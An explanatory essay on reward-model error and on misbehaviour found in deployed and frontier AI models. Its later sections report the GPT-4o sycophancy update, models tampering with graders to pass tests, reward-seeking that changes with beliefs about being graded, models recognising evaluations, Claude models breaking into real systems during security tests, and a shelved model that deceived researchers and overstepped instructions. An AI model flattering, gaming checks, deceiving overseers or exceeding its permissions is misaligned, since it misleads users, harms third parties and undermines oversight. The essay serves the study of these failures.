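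Dependence between the error and the true reward can even reverse the effect of tail weight. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example in which the error follows a power law and large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. Among replies that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is about $m^{-(b-1)}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, the average is 0.01 if $b$ is 3 and 0.0001 if $b$ is 5, so the lighter tail does more harm. The example is artificial, but it means a developer cannot safely rank reward models by tail weight alone.

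### Newer measurements

More recent evidence on tails is broadly consistent with the 2024 result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping each score's sign.

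This change preserves the order of all scores, so it has no effect on accuracy or on best-of-N. But in training with a KL penalty, it made the gold reward rise and then collapse. With Rényi penalties, which like the chi-squared penalty are more sensitive than KL to large probability ratios, the gold reward levelled off instead. This may be partly because the Rényi penalties were stronger, since a Rényi penalty of order 2 or more is never smaller than a KL penalty with the same weight.

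Zhang and colleagues also found heavier tails without altering the scores. They trained a small language model to produce raw token sequences that Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, would score highly. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution. Scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. The setting was artificial because Skywork saw the replies without their prompts. A tail can also be heavier than a normal distribution's and still count as light. Even so, the result suggests that the tail a developer measures on ordinary replies may differ from the one that policy training produces.

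Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested a common measure, the tail index, on toxicity scores of language model outputs. The index is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The toxicity scores were probabilities, and they gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the limits at 0 and 1, the indices were between about −0.18 and 0.

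Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or formally check whether their estimates were stable. The mistakes in Zhou's tests mostly made tails look too heavy, so they give no particular reason to doubt a finding of light tails. But a tail index of zero would not show that tails are light, because the log-normal distribution has an index of zero and is heavy-tailed under the definition above.

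A single index per reward model may also hide differences between prompts. Hsu and colleagues estimated the shape of the top scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 replies to each, and found that it varied widely. But their scores are bounded, and they call a tail heavy when many replies score close to the maximum, so their results are not evidence about heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

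When correct answers are available, a developer can check whether the top-scored replies are correct without analyzing the tails. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scored eighth of replies was correct at least as often as replies overall. All six exceptions were on programming problems.

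Some of these exceptions were serious. For three reward models, choosing a reply at random worked better than best-of-N at any N. Going from one draw to 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Starling-7B has the same name and size as the reward model whose scores on chat replies looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

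A change in format can also expose an error. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When a reward model built on Tulu 3 was given both question and answer, its results did not clearly decline with more draws. When it was given only the answer, they peaked at four draws and then fell by 6 percentage points. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the change in format may have caused the drop.

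These results support the view that errors near the theoretical limit are uncommon, at least for up to 32 draws on questions with checkable answers. They cannot rule out a decline with more draws. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some number of draws, another curve exists that nearly matches it over that range but later returns to the level of random choice. For example, if a reward model badly misjudges one reply in a million, the error can change the average result of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1% of the reward range, but it could determine most results of best-of-10-million.

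### Two precedents

Computer scientists have seen this kind of gap between theory and practice before. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints by moving between the corners of the set of allowed solutions. It is usually fast on practical problems, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with $n$ variables on which a standard version visits all $2^n$ corners, or about $10^{15}$ corners for 50 variables.

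Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the problem, a little random noise changes its numbers, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. For one version of the algorithm, they proved that this average grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the inverse of the noise level. The slow cases depend so closely on exact numbers that small inaccuracies in real data are enough to avoid them.

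Some reward errors are similarly fragile, since a reward model trained with another random seed does not share them. But Eisenstein and colleagues found other errors in every member of their ensembles, and changing the seed does not remove those.

The order of events also differs. In smoothed analysis, the noise is added after the adversary has chosen an input, so it can spoil that choice. In training, the optimiser comes last and searches a reward model whose random errors already exist. Retraining with a new seed may remove one exploitable error and introduce another. A smoothed analysis of reward models would therefore have to show that most of the reward models that training could produce are safe to optimise, not just that any particular error is unlikely to recur.

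The theory of neural networks is a closer precedent. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds cover every function the model could have learned. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere showed that standard image networks can fit random labels. A bound that covers everything such a network can fit must allow for functions that fit the training data but do no better than chance on new data, so it is vacuous.

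Zhang and colleagues, who describe such bounds as worst-case, give a small example of how loose they can be. The quantity they want to bound is at most 0.18 in all the versions they calculate. The bound that covers every possible choice is 832. A bound based on how much the choice depends on the data is about 72, which is still about 400 times too large.

Researchers responded to the vacuous bounds in two ways. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated a bound for particular trained networks instead of for everything the networks could represent. On a simple task with images of digits, it guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16%, and the actual rate was about 3%. In 2019, Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and others trained over 10,000 networks and tested how well more than 40 proposed measures ranked them by generalisation. Some measures with theoretical support ranked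 the networks in roughly the wrong order, while measures of how sensitive a network is to changes in its parameters did better.

This history is a reason to test reward guarantees rather than dismiss them as loose. It does not show that reward errors will also be mild. Researchers can measure generalisation with fresh examples from the same distribution, but optimising a policy changes the distribution, and the true reward remains unknown.

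### What a comparable test would look like

A test of this kind for reward guarantees could have four steps:

1. Choose a gold reward and train many reward models on its labels, varying their size, starting model, data and labelling errors.
2. Record each reward model's benchmark scores and compute each available bound.
3. Optimise several policies against each reward model, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning.
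4. Measure the resulting harm under the gold reward, and check which numbers from the second step rank the reward models correctly.

The second step exposes a weakness in some guarantees. The regret bound for the chi-squared penalty depends only on the reward model's mean squared error and the comparison policy's coefficient. That coefficient is the same for every reward model, so the bound ranks reward models by mean squared error alone, which is an average-case measurement. A bound that includes the learned policy's coefficient could rank them differently, but only after training.

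The test needs many reward models. Malik and colleagues used 17 for PPO. If a measure's correlation with harm is 0.6 across 17 reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.84, compared with about 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 models. The test also needs several policies, since one policy's ranking may not hold for another. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found this for reward models that score each step of a solution, one of which had only moderate benchmark scores but came first on four of six tasks.

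Measuring harm is the most demanding part. A tester needs roughly 235,000 replies from each policy to distinguish one that fails once in 10,000 replies from one that fails twice as often. Rare-event methods could reduce that number. The gold reward must also score some replies far lower than others, or the test will measure ordinary quality rather than harm.

No published study appears to have run this test, though existing studies cover parts of it. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with regret but computed no worst-case bounds. Skalse and colleagues tested distances that carry regret guarantees, but only on random rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the advantage of these distances marginal and notes that they take more computation.

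The study by Gui and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. For each of their 65 combinations, they used half the data to measure how much better the top-scored eighth of replies was than average, and to choose a limit on the number of draws. They then tested that limit on the other half, and it clearly improved the results in nine of 130 cases.

They then calculated how often each measure ranked one of those nine cases as riskier than a case outside that group. The measure based on top-scored replies did so 98.3% of the time and ordinary ranking accuracy 97.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without knowing the right answers, did so only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

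Ranking accuracy therefore did very well here, but under favourable conditions. Gui and colleagues measured it on the same tasks and policies' replies that they used for best-of-N, whereas a public benchmark uses other prompts and other models' replies. They did not test reinforcement learning, where accuracy has been a less reliable guide, and they counted wrong answers instead of dangerous ones. Their measure of top-scored replies focuses on the kind of replies that optimisation favours, but it is still an average over a sample and guarantees nothing about replies outside that sample.

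## What failures in large deployed and frontier models show

Experiments with gold rewards leave out much of what happens when a company trains and releases a large model. The model learns from several rewards at once, and the company uses many tests to decide whether to release it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have published accounts of which tests detected failures in advance and which did not. Some of the failures had little to do with a learned reward, so evaluating a reward model would not have predicted them.

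### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

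OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains the model on several weighted reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

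A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply a 1 and a flattering one a 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 1. The combined scores depend on the weights:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Suppose the weight starts at 30% and each of two changes adds 10 points. The honest reply stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both, so only a test of the model with both changes can detect the problem.

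The combined model's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

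A larger user trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial shared the new reward signal's bias towards agreeable replies. Adding users would have reduced the random error in the results but not this bias.

Measuring average sycophancy would have been enough to catch the failure, because it was not rare. If 5% of replies had become clearly sycophantic, a sample of 200 would have contained about ten of them. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers were in effect searching for failures on a small scale, and only their check gave any warning.

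A worst-case bound would have helped only if someone had already identified the right true reward. If a developer measures a reward's error against user ratings, the regret bound limits how far those ratings can fall, and they were not falling. Adding a second candidate for the true reward does not solve this. If a developer treats the primary signal and the user ratings in the example above as the two possible true rewards, both max-min training and minimax regret produce a policy that gives the flattering reply about 56% of the time. When the primary signal is the true reward, that policy earns 0.78 out of a possible 1, so the guarantee holds even though the policy flatters users more than half the time.

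OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an optional early trial for some users. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or hallucination, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. Before this, it had mostly used its tests for those two problems to track progress.

### Loopholes in automatic graders

For tasks such as coding, developers often replace the learned reward with a program that checks the answer. This avoids the errors that come from fitting a model to human choices, but the program is still a proxy reward. A policy that passes the tests without solving the problem receives full reward.

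*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) introduces an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the code that checks its solution. Passing the check is the proxy reward and a correct solution is the true reward, so the researchers could count exactly how often a model cheated. Open-weight models fine-tuned on another model's answers learned to cheat when as little as 1% of those answers contained cheating. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

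This result shows a weakness in penalties that keep a policy near familiar outputs. Suppose a model cheats once in a million replies before fine-tuning on contaminated data and once in a hundred afterwards, and the developer uses the fine-tuned model as the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always cheats then falls from 1,000,000 to 100. The KL penalty on that policy falls from $13.8\beta$ to $4.6\beta$, and the chi-squared penalty falls from about $500{,}000\beta$ to about $50\beta$.

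The contamination also raises the grader's root-mean-square error from 0.001 to 0.1, because more of the reference policy's replies now get a 1 when they are worth 0. With $\beta$ set to that error, the exact chi-squared policy is guaranteed to lose at most 0.2 relative to the reference policy, up from 0.002. The theorem's assumptions still hold, but the protection is weaker because the reference policy has learned to cheat, and the penalty is smaller for replies that policy gives often.

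A developer can detect this kind of cheating without a gold reward by setting tasks that no honest solution can pass. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases. A correct program fails those tests, so a program that passes has cheated, either by exiting before the tests run or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The pass rate on such tasks is an ordinary average that directly measures the rate of cheating.

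The researchers used this environment to train models to cheat, and a version with the loopholes closed to train models that did not. They wanted to know whether the harm from learning to cheat could stay confined to cheating, since training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour sometimes leads to others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". They tried to prevent it by first training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not work. A grader's errors can therefore cause more damage than the reward lost on the graded tasks, which is all that the regret bounds measure.

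*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar results from four training games with different loopholes. One loophole lets a model tamper with its reward, and another lets it evaluate its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to. These games and the *Countdown-Code* environment are designed to make cheating possible, so their cheating rates do not apply to the training of commercial models.

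The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations of frontier models, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. If a model solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on another 10%, its average score is 50% unless someone checks how it got the answers. Running more tasks would not correct the score, but reading the transcripts of successful attempts might.

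### Models that learn to please the grader

Even if every loophole were closed, a policy that behaves well might be doing what its users want, or it might be doing what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

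Reward-seeking is hard to measure because the two motives usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which graders reward one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation.
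2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks.
4. They subtracted the rate at which the second copy used the first style from the rate at which the first copy did.

If the first copy uses a style 70% of the time and the second uses it 20% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A single set of documents would not be enough, because a model exposed to documents about a grader's preference may use the style as if users shared that preference, or only because the documents mention the style.

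They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion.

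To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested it on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to exploit their rewards. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style feature was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap rose much less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The unmodified model's 33-point gap suggests that a moderate gap alone is not a sign of unusual training. The o3 results also come from a single run, and they do not measure how often any released product misbehaves.

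Reward-seeking limits what a perfect reward could guarantee. If the reward is exactly right on every training prompt and the policy maximises it, the reward error and the regret are both zero on those prompts. But the policy may be honest only because it believes its honesty is being graded, and it may stop being honest when it believes otherwise. The bound still holds for the training prompts, but it doesn't cover situations where the policy believes it is not being graded. A higher average score on the same kind of prompts wouldn't help either. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, since a reward-seeking model may do well on later alignment tests.

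They expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simple mathematical model, gives a possible reason. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates, spread evenly over ten environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment is reinforced by at most 1,000 updates, while working out what the grader rewards can pay off in all of them. With 1,000 environments, the narrow habit gets at most ten updates, and the general strategy can still get 10,000. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The variety needed follows a power law, so if a trait that starts out ten times rarer needs three times as much variety, one that starts out a hundred times rarer needs nine times as much. The analysis offers this only as a hypothesis about real training.

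Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but suppose one always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one 96% of the time. Then only 400 of 10,000 tests without a failure show how it behaves when unsuspecting, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is about 0.75% rather than 0.03%. AISI found that two other Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

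### Break-ins during security tests

A model's belief that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

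Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models, so it had some warning from its tests of how the models might behave, but not that they would have access to real systems. Training rewards may have contributed to both problems, but a more accurate reward model would not have corrected the network settings.

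The investigation also shows how a search can miss cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access that Anthropic had overlooked, so reading the first set more carefully would not have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

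The known incidents provide a small test of how well the search detects incidents, much like the planted errors suggested earlier for reward models. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would do so 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the search could still be missing about half of all incidents. Even this limit holds only if unknown incidents resemble the known ones, which all came from one partner's evaluations.

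### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. The company had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

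In 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o model that users liked, despite vague doubts from testers, but in 2026 it held back a more capable model because of how that model behaved in tests. This time the tests found a problem before release. OpenAI was also now looking for deception and overstepping instructions, whereas it had no release test for sycophancy in 2025.

These reports do not establish why the model behaved as it did. A learned reward may have favoured replies that looked successful, an automatic grader may have had loopholes, or the model may have learned to seek reward more generally. The remedy depends on the cause, since better comparisons could correct a reward model but would do little about a faulty grader. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether the assumptions behind a regret bound held.

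A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model deceives researchers in a test, it can deceive people and sometimes does, however it interpreted the situation. If it passes, the developer still has to ask whether the test covered the right cases and whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

Repeated testing makes a pass even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a set of tests catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If a developer adjusts such a model and retests it five times without making it any safer, and the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one version passes. Choosing the version that passes optimises against the tests and favours their errors, just as best-of-N sampling favours a reward model's errors. Keeping some tests out of development reduces this problem.

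### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also have to judge the risk from models that have passed their tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, based on a combination of claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would stop them.

The evidence on hidden misalignment has four parts: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the current models' training, and an assessment of their behaviour. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether all four could fail for the same reason. If each had a 20% chance of missing severe misalignment and the misses were independent, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a model's ability to recognise evaluations, made them always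 miss it together, the figure would be 20%. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes as a limitation.

In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

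An argument from limited capability has the same logical form as a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every reward function. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it does not matter which reward it learned or what it is trying to achieve. Nobody has to know the true reward, measure coverage or choose an uncertainty set, so the argument is more practical for today's frontier models than the regret bounds.

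The argument's main assumption is that tests reveal what a model can do. A model that hides some of its abilities would violate that assumption, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. The argument also becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. The 2026 report warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so a developer cannot assume that a limit established for earlier models still holds.

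Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for low risk has to rest on its alignment or on safeguards such as monitoring. The 2026 report claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with unknown, pervasive misalignment. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.
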